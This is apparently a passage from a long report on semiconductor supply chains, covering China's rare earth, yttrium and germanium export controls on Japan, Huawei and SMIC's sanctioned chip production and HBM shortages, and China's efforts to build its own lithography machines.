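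### Japan's fifteen years of preparation

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim. China stopped rare earth exports to Japan for a time, though it never admitted doing so. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 by August 2011. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas and duties at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014.

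Japan meanwhile funded an alternative supplier, Lynas, an Australian company that mines in Australia and refines in Malaysia. In 2011 JOGMEC, a state agency that secures supplies of energy and minerals, and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million in equity and loans into Lynas. In 2023 JOGMEC agreed to put in another 200 million Australian dollars ($134 million) so that Lynas could produce heavy rare earths. Lynas first separated two of these, dysprosium and terbium, in 2025, 14 years after Japan's first investment.

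The usual measure of Japan's success is the fall in China's share of its rare earth imports, from about 90% to about 60%. Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) gives 60%, and Caixin Global (2026) gives 58%. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* gives a higher figure of 80%, and Bloomberg put the share at 76% for January 2026. One month's figure is unreliable because imports vary so much from month to month, as Maekawa and Inajima (2026) note in *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports*, which reports that only about one ton came from Malaysia in January.

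A combined share also hides differences between elements. Japan could buy neodymium and praseodymium from Lynas, but it still relied on China for refined heavy rare earths. China's later controls focused on the heavy elements.

### China's controls in 2025 and 2026

China built a legal system for export licences in the early 2020s, while the United States was tightening controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 China began to require licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Magnet exports dropped sharply in April and May, and some carmakers and other manufacturers temporarily stopped production lines. General Motors was reportedly affected too, although it had signed a contract for American-made magnets in 2023. The Chinese government then granted licences, and magnet exports for the whole year were higher than in 2024, but exports of the seven elements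 themselves fell.

Sanderson regards this combination as the policy's most important feature. Foreign manufacturers could still buy finished Chinese magnets, but foreign magnet makers struggled to buy the ingredients they needed to compete.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They covered equipment and technology for every stage from mining to magnet making, and required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some trade between other countries. A product could fall under the rules if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value. China suspended the rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended a general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony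 to the United States until 27 January, according to Global Times's *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 licences remain in force.

Japan has had no such relief. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would help defend Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with civilian and military uses if they might strengthen Japan's military. Civilian buyers could still apply for licences, but few shipments arrived. 华侨网's *日本：这四个月，从中国进口，零* (2026) reports an analysis by the newspaper Nikkei, which found that Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the same period of 2024. In four of those six months, Japan imported no dysprosium from China.

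Yttrium is the most immediate problem for chipmakers. Etching machines use plasma, an electrically charged gas that wears away the inside of the machine. Particles that come loose can fall on a wafer and ruin chips, so equipment makers coat some parts with yttrium compounds. In the first nine months of 2026 China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan, down from 887 tonnes a year before. Japan bought more from other countries, but its total imports fell by about 70%. By November yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and about $9,100 in China.

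Officials and traders in Japan warned that shortages could disrupt chip production within months, according to a Financial Times report cited by EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's industry minister disputed this, and the memory maker Kioxia said its production was unaffected for now. Both sides could be right, because companies between the refinery and the fab hold stocks that take time to run out.

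Germanium shortages have already reached equipment makers. China produces 68.6% of the world's supply of this metal, which is not a rare earth. Carbon dioxide lasers need germanium lenses, and chip and equipment makers use these lasers to cut wafers, drill holes and generate EUV light. South Korean laser makers buy most of their lenses from Japan. 권 (2026) reports in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* that a Japanese lens maker had about a year's stock of germanium at the start of 2026 and nearly used it up by December. Waiting times for lenses have grown from at most about a year to three or four years. China aimed its export restriction at Japan, but it also delayed South Korean companies.

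The shortage also extends to tungsten, which chipmakers use in several materials (Ma, *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, 2026). China's exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan were 94.7% lower in August 2026 than a year before, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Exports of finished magnets fell by only 17.1%.

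### New supply outside China

The US government committed almost $3 billion in equity, loans and grants to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026. It also guaranteed MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. When the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. MP Materials recorded $8.1 million of income from this guarantee in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Japan's new agreement with Lynas in March 2026 has the same minimum price.

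The planned dates for new production vary by product.

| Project | Product | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium | Producing since 2025 | Sanderson |
| MP Materials, California | Dysprosium and terbium | Start-up planned from mid-2026 | Sanderson |
| USA Rare Earth, Colorado | Yttrium oxide | First delivery from a demonstration plant, November 2026 | 王 |
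| Lynas, Malaysia | Yttrium | Second half of 2027 at the earliest; Lynas plans for 2028 | 王 |
| Solvay, France | Rare earths from Brazilian material that contains yttrium | First shipments of material expected in 2028 | 王 |
| Several companies, United States | Up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year | Potentially by 2030 | Sanderson |

The United States imports about 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and even a quarter of the planned magnet capacity would produce four times that amount. Heavy rare earths and refined metals are harder to secure because few companies outside China produce them.

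### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Critics of export controls often argue that they can work only once, because customers respond by finding other suppliers. Makioka and Zhang similarly suggest, based on South Korea's experience, that controls by one country may be ineffective when companies can switch suppliers.

Hydrogen fluoride fits this argument well. Japan's share of South Korea's imports of the chemical fell by more than two-thirds within a year, which hurt Japanese companies. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a supplier, fell by 88% in the third quarter of 2019, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*. Other countries were already making the chemical, and Korean companies were able to expand.

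Photoresist is a weaker example. Japan's share of imports fell by 28 percentage points in six years but was still about two-thirds in 2024. The controls also covered so little of the market that one can't attribute the whole decline to them.

The argument has so far failed for heavy rare earths. China cut Japan off in 2010, and 15 years later it could do more damage than before. The risk of another cut-off did not persuade private companies to build refineries that might lose money for years, so governments had to pay for them. Until 2025, most governments other than Japan's spent little. Sanderson thinks China also benefited from its controls, because they probably influenced Trump's decision to lower American tariffs.

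These cases suggest that a chokepoint weakens quickly when other companies already make the product and slowly when a rival has to build several unprofitable stages at once. The larger American programme may change the outcome for rare earths, but its main plants will not show results before the end of the decade. Delivery figures for non-Chinese dysprosium and yttrium in 2028 would be a better test than the capacity companies have announced.

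### Can the old supplier win its customers back?

Japan recovered very little of its hydrogen fluoride business. Its sales to South Korea grew by 33.5% in 2021, when demand for chips was booming, but only to $12.5 million. Judging by Asia Economy's growth rates for earlier years, this was less than a fifth of the 2018 value. Korean chipmakers had already tested new suppliers and had little reason to go back.

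By 2020, Japanese photoresist sales to South Korea were above their 2018 level because South Korea was making more chips. But Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports kept falling, including after the dispute ended. Korean buyers kept their other suppliers even though relations between the two governments were improving.

Rare earths offer better evidence that buyers return to their old supplier. Japan bought 235 tonnes of yttrium from China in the first half of 2013, a low point after the 2010 dispute. Later figures imply that its total yttrium imports rose to almost 800 tonnes in the first half of 2024, when it bought from only three countries besides China. By 2026 it was buying from 12. Japanese companies had apparently gone back to Chinese yttrium once it was cheap and available, and looked widely for alternatives only when supplies stopped again. But they had few other places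 to buy it, so low prices may not have been the main reason they went back.

A dominant supplier can keep its position by lowering prices enough to bankrupt new competitors, even if it does not win back every customer. The guaranteed prices for MP Materials and Lynas are important because they protect against this, but the protection is imperfect. The contracts cover only particular products from particular companies, and MP Materials' guarantee uses price data from a firm in Beijing.

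### What the owner of a fab would still have to buy

A company that built its own chip factory would need all these materials from its first day. It would buy photoresist and hydrogen fluoride directly, but it would get yttrium coatings, germanium lenses and magnets mostly as parts of machines, perhaps without knowing where its suppliers' suppliers got them. Terafab would face the same problem. If it made its own machines, it would still need these materials and would have to buy them directly.

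Stockpiling is the cheapest defence. Ten tonnes of yttrium oxide would have cost about $90,000 at the Chinese price of November 2026 and about $16.5 million at the North American price. A large AI company could easily afford either. But it would have to predict which materials would become scarce and buy them before a crisis. A stockpile also only delays the effects of a shortage, as the Japanese lens maker's one-year supply of germanium did.

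A company would find it far harder to produce rare earths itself, because a mine yields all of them together. In the type of ore found at Mountain Pass, dysprosium makes up about 0.03% of the rare earth content, so the company would have to process more than 3,000 tonnes of mixed rare earths to get one tonne of dysprosium. Over 80% of the mixture would be lanthanum and cerium, which the world already has in surplus. Other ores contain more dysprosium, but a company that wanted only enough for its own machines would still have to run a much larger chemical business than it needed.

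A government can also get most of the same powers from material suppliers as from chip suppliers. China requires licence applicants to state who will use the material and for what, so its officials learn about foreign supply chains that even the companies in them do not fully understand. German carmakers had to promise with each batch of magnets that they would not use them for military purposes. China can also refuse or delay a licence.

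But only the government that controls a material has these powers. The United States could not use Chinese yttrium to make an American AI company accept inspections, and China might cut off a company that American regulators had no complaint about. A company that made its own chips could escape some of the pressure its own government can apply through suppliers and remain just as exposed to pressure from a foreign government.

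## AI chips made under sanctions by Huawei and SMIC

In 2019 the United States put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Huawei lost access to TSMC a year later and has since helped build a mostly Chinese supply chain for its phone chips and its AI processors, called Ascend. By late 2026 it was making more Ascends than ever, but they were far weaker than Nvidia's processors, and by one estimate about a third of them used foreign memory.

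### From TSMC to SMIC

Huawei designs chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, but it used to rely on TSMC to make the best ones. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis based on its teardown of a recent Huawei phone chip, describes Huawei as having been one of TSMC's largest customers. Huawei was the only buyer of TSMC's first process to use EUV lithography, and it and Apple were among the first to use the 5 nm process that followed. Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020. It then put Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones, but export controls limited those to 4G networks.

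In 2022 the United States extended its restrictions to the whole Chinese chip industry, as Lee recounts in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (2026). SMIC was already shipping some 7 nm chips by then. In late 2023, after about three years without a flagship processor of its own, Huawei released the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor that SMIC made on an improved 7 nm process known as N+2. The recovery was fast, but Huawei still had its designers and SMIC already had a working factory.

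SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 phone chip in late 2025, as TechInsights confirmed by examining the chip's structure (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a similar process that is now several generations old. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the leading Android phones of three years earlier. Its efficiency is worse, as Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work on a standard test than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5.

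The phone chip isn't entirely Chinese either. The Pro version that Ahmad and Wagner opened contained Samsung memory of a generation still in use, so the memory had not come from an old stockpile. Some of the more expensive Pro Max phones had memory from CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory.

### Integration by alliance

Huawei owns some of the companies in its supply chain but has not tried to own every stage. It develops technology with other suppliers, and the Chinese government steers still others.

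Chipmaking tools are an example of the first kind. According to The Decoder, Huawei launched a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and has been expanding its own factories. In 2025, The Decoder reported a forecast that these factories could match or exceed SMIC's capacity within a year. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI still described SMIC as Huawei's manufacturing partner. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that the two companies were also working together on process technology, and that export controls did not cover all of Huawei's new factories.

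Huawei can't get the American software that most chip designers use, so Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have written their own. Researchers at Peking University recently announced a prototype for designing chips with stacked layers, but it covers much less than the full range of American products.

An alliance is cheaper than ownership because each firm pays for and masters only its own stage of production. But Huawei can't decide alone who gets its partners' output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

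The Chinese government can also overrule the members of Huawei's alliance. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. This spreads the knowledge, so American sanctions on SMIC alone will have less effect. It also means that Beijing could make Huawei's most important manufacturer share its best technology with a competitor. Huawei has escaped some of the leverage of American suppliers by depending more on companies that its own government can instruct. An autonomous AI enterprise that built a similar alliance at home would be in the same position.

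### How older machines print finer lines

SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with DUV light. It uses immersion lithography, in which a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer focuses the light more sharply. A single exposure still can't print parallel lines with a pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, of less than about 80 nanometres.

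A factory can get a smaller pitch by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. It can also print a row of ridges once, coat their sides with a thin film, and then remove the ridges. The film from the two sides of each ridge forms two lines, at half the original pitch. Repeating the process produces four lines for each original ridge. Further exposures cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

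In SMIC's N+3 process, the fins that form the transistors appear to start at a pitch of 128 nanometres and end at 32, which requires doubling the number of lines twice. The finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which is also too small for a single doubling. In TSMC's N6 process, these wires are about 40 nanometres apart, so one doubling is enough. SMIC therefore does more work than TSMC to reach roughly the same density.

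Every extra step takes machine time, and the factory has to align each new pattern with the ones below it. Small errors accumulate and ruin more chips. EUV light draws such patterns in fewer steps. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 cannot match N6 on cost or maturity, though they give no price per wafer. They think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre with its next process, N+4, but would probably have to quadruple the lines in two more layers.

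The yield problem is worse for AI processors than for phone chips because AI processors are larger. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of chips that work, is roughly *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the chip's area. In an example from Epoch AI, a manufacturing line with a 70% yield for phone chips of 137 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12% for chips of 800 square millimetres.

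This may explain why the newest Ascend uses smaller pieces of silicon (*dies*) than its predecessor. The 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the 950, joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the yield would be about 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller one. Because the smaller dies also take up less of the wafer, each wafer would supply more than three times as many complete processors. These yields are calculated from an assumed starting figure of 70%, not measured on Ascend chips. The smaller dies also leave less room for arithmetic circuits.

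### Ascend output and performance

SemiAnalysis put output of Huawei's Ascend processors at 507,000 in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites.

Huawei's Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do, because dies made by TSMC may have been enough for all of it. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these dies, despite the controls. Huawei would have needed only about 2.6 million, even if every Ascend made in those years contained two. The newer Ascend 950 will depend much more on SMIC, so production in 2026 and 2027 will be better evidence.

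Epoch AI's 2026 comparison with Nvidia covers the number of chips and their computing power. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, measured here using very imprecise four-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Processors made or sold, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Processors, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
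| Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | 4 terabytes a second (950DT version) | 8 terabytes a second |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Total output in H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and even the top of Epoch AI's range is only 6%. Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic for some of the work of running a trained model. Both per-dollar comparisons rely on a guess at the Ascend's price.

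Huawei's chips probably compare less well with Nvidia's in practice than they do on peak speed. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so developers get less of the chip's theoretical speed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. CANN could improve as more Chinese developers have to use it and report its faults.

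In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next chip. It now plans to release the Ascend 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the 960DT will arrive three quarters earlier than planned and that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand. Nvidia is also improving its chips, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027. An earlier launch would narrow that gap for a few months at most and would not give Huawei more memory.

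### Memory as a separate limit

Huawei could have more processor dies than it can use. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis's main scenario for making millions of Ascend dies needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. But the dies also need high-bandwidth memory, which SMIC does not make.

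The United States tightened controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024. Before the rules took effect, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production includes several kinds of memory that the company is using to fill the gap.

| Processor | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
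|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei seems to have split the 950 into two versions because of the shortage. When an AI model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the processor rereads the model's parameters from memory for each piece. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is for the first stage, and the 950DT is for the second. The 950PR's memory can move only half as much data per second as that of the older 910C.

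Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on 28 October that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, within two months. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the plans. One said that the memory performed more like SK hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests and would cost more than foreign HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* said that small-scale production had already begun. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) said that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. If none of the 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM were finished in time, Huawei would make about 1.26 million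 Ascends in 2026, and its computing output would fall to a little over 3% of Nvidia's.

Huawei is also shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, Downing notes. Huawei plans to reveal a design with twice as many data connections per unit area as the memory Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A good design would help, but CXMT's main difficulty so far has been manufacturing. The shortage is already affecting customers. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, Reuters reported.

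Some HBM still reaches China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that it is enough for about 150,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026, but calls these figures highly speculative. These amounts are too small to change the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI also tested an implausible case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

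Epoch AI expects that if Huawei relies only on Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it makes will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 the gap is mostly due to memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Epoch expects growing Chinese production to reduce the difference in memory to about 11 times, but it also expects Nvidia's improved chips to get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. Huawei would therefore need better processors as well as more memory to catch up. These forecasts depend on CXMT expanding its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and on which memory Nvidia chooses for chips it has not yet released.

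### Larger clusters and more electricity

Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. IEEE ComSoc reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairs, conceded that a single Ascend chip can't match an Nvidia chip but said that Huawei's large clusters, called SuperPoDs, are the most powerful in the world.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950s. At 2 petaflops each, they have a combined peak of 16,384 petaflops. An Nvidia B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops, so about 1,214 of them would match that peak. Nvidia puts 72 in a rack, so they would fill 17 racks. The SuperPoD needs 128 computing racks and about 1,000 square metres of floor, according to TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap*.

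Huawei therefore uses almost seven times as many processors for the same peak speed. Its system would use no more electricity than Nvidia's only if each Ascend, with its share of the networking and cooling, drew less than 15% as much power as a B300, which is very unlikely for a chip made on an older process. Epoch AI puts an Ascend's consumption at hundreds of watts. At 500 watts each, the processors in one SuperPoD would draw about 4 megawatts, before counting anything else in the building.

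All 72 processors in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it links 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections and may be delayed. The cluster works well if programmers can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips, as they can with some models made of many small specialised parts. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge the system's real speed.

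The next SuperPoD will have 15,488 chips and nearly four times the computing power of the Atlas 950, based on figures in Converge Digest. About half of that improvement comes from using more chips. Using more chips to make up for weaker ones makes Huawei's computing easier for a government to find, because the same work needs a bigger building and a larger grid connection. A company that settled for weaker chips to avoid foreign suppliers would have the same problem.

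Huawei also wants to stack two or more layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Huawei reports that the first of these has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. The first Ascend with stacked circuits is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship something similar made with a much finer process. A stack works only if all its layers work, so stacking reduces the share of working chips most when the chips are large. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would.

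Stacking needs bonding machines, and the leading suppliers, EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands, can still sell them to China. Epoch AI thinks this is probably one reason Huawei chose the method. China accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Chinese companies have begun to make competing machines, but for now Huawei's plan to get around one foreign chokepoint depends on other foreign suppliers, whose governments could restrict sales.

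### Did export controls slow China or speed it up?

Huawei's phones provide the clearest evidence that the controls slowed it. In 2020 TSMC made Huawei's best phone chip on its 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC would have to reach N+4 to match that process's density, so five years after losing TSMC, Huawei was still using a less dense process, while TSMC had moved to newer ones. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5–7 nm until at least the end of the decade because it can't buy EUV machines and China's own are unlikely to be ready before then. The shortage of HBM and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia also suggest that Chinese developers would have more computing power if they could buy freely.

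The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Huawei had good reason to order from TSMC until the United States stopped it, and those orders did not help SMIC. Xu said in 2025 that the restrictions had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. A year later he said that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei acknowledges that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also describes Chinese firms gaining as Nvidia retreats. Some analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

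Market share is a poor measure of Huawei's progress because it rises whenever Nvidia can't sell in China, even if Chinese buyers end up with less computing power in total. Many of these buyers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, including in data centres abroad.

Sales growth is also hard to interpret. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times its level a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents such results as evidence that tighter American controls are speeding up self-sufficiency. But CXMT's chief executive credited more production capacity and higher memory prices during a worldwide shortage, and high prices benefit foreign memory makers too.

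China was also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls. The government announced its Made in China 2025 plan, which included chips, in 2015, four years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. The controls probably affected chipmakers' customers more, since a company like Huawei would not have moved its best designs to SMIC voluntarily.

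The evidence supports both sides because they are mostly measuring different things. The controls have greatly reduced the computing power Huawei can supply in the 2020s, but they have also encouraged China to build up its own chip factories, chip-design software and memory production, which will make future controls less effective. A government that mainly wants to delay a rival for several years can reasonably count this as a success, but it is a worse result for one that wants to keep the same leverage indefinitely.

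CXMT's production over the next two years will be the best test of the controls on memory. If its HBM yield stays near 30%, Huawei will have little to replace the stockpile of foreign HBM, and the controls will have worked at the stage where China was weakest. If the yield approaches SK hynix's 70% and production grows as SemiAnalysis forecasts, the United States will have lost most of its leverage over memory about four years after first using it.

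## China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

SMIC still depends on ASML for the DUV machines that print its most advanced chips. China is trying to end this dependence by building both DUV and EUV machines itself. By late 2026, a state-owned company in Shanghai had started making DUV machines and planned to make about five in the first year. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen had also built a prototype EUV machine by then, but there were no reports that it had made a working chip.

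### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin, since no ordinary lamp or laser is bright enough at such a short wavelength. It drops tiny beads of the tin through a chamber and fires a laser at them 50,000 times a second. In ASML's design, a weak pulse flattens each bead and a stronger one turns it into plasma, at about 200,000 degrees Celsius according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The plasma gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which a curved mirror collects.

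A brighter light source lets the machine expose more wafers per hour. In 2018 ASML had a 250-watt source that supported volume production at 125 wafers per hour, and in April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt one, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*.

Most of the EUV light never reaches the wafer. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine keeps the light's whole path in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors, which have dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflect only about 70% of the light that hits them, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth, and each takes months to make. The mask, which carries the circuit pattern, is a mirror too.

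The machine then has to print the pattern in the right place. A chip has dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the ones below to within a few nanometres. Sensors find marks that earlier steps left on the wafer, and a moving table shifts the wafer to match while the light sweeps across it.

Finally, the machine has to run reliably, because it costs around $250 million and a chipmaker can't afford to leave it idle for long. The exploding tin scatters debris that can coat the nearest mirror, so the light source has to be clean as well as bright. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once its light source was powerful and reliable and did not cause too much contamination.

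ASML depends on specialist firms for key parts of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Two German companies, Carl Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser, and the light source comes from Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, count 5,100 suppliers to ASML and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial chips made with them did not appear until 2019. The company spent more than €6 billion on research and development over 17 years.

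### Four milestones

News of a Chinese "breakthrough" in lithography can refer to any of four achievements:

- a working component, such as a light source;
- a working machine, which prints patterns on wafers;
- saleable chips, which require a machine accurate and reliable enough for a factory to trust with customers' orders;
- a cheap fleet, meaning many such machines that make chips at a competitive cost.

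In 2025 some commentators called a Chinese EUV light source a "DeepSeek moment" for lithography. In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, Hutcheson (2025) replied that the device was not a lithography tool and was "little more than a lightbulb". He considered it a version of Western technology from about 15 years earlier, with a twentieth of the power.

Low and colleagues think only large-scale commercial use is worth forecasting, because reaching that stage takes a toolmaker and its customers years of working together. Many faults show up only after a machine has processed thousands of wafers.

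### The domestic DUV machine

China got furthest with immersion DUV. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai equipment maker, began testing a prototype in 2025. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, 28 July 2026) identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company has two state-owned shareholders, 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital and no website. It has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, an older Chinese lithography firm.

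The production figures come from The Information, which reported the day before that the manufacturer would make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It expected SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT to receive machines by the end of 2026. Reuters relied on a single unnamed source, who said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase similarly told investors that making a handful of machines is very different from making machines that can run in high-volume production.

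Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report from September that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine and that Huawei was trying it on its own production lines. Huawei was also investing in the suppliers and helping them get their machines into Chinese fabs. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described this as project management. (Yuliangsheng began as part of the toolmaker SiCarrier, with which Huawei denies any affiliation.)

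The coordination matters because a new machine improves only through use, and a fab that tests one risks losing wafers it could have sold. Few chipmakers would take that risk while they could still buy from ASML. Huawei can accept the losses on its own lines, and it has enough influence to persuade others to do the same. Owning both the toolmaker and the factory would give a company an advantage at this stage.

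But the machine is not fully Chinese, because its projection lenses come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from second-hand ASML machines, since China gets parts for its EUV project that way. If so, Aishengna could make only as many machines as it could find old lenses for, unless a Chinese firm learns to make new ones, and this limit would apply to the 20 machines planned for 2027.

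Even 20 would be modest, since China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, or some 45 a year. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares five Chinese lithography machines a year with 130 from ASML. It finds that Chinese toolmakers are doing much better in etching and in depositing materials on wafers than in lithography.

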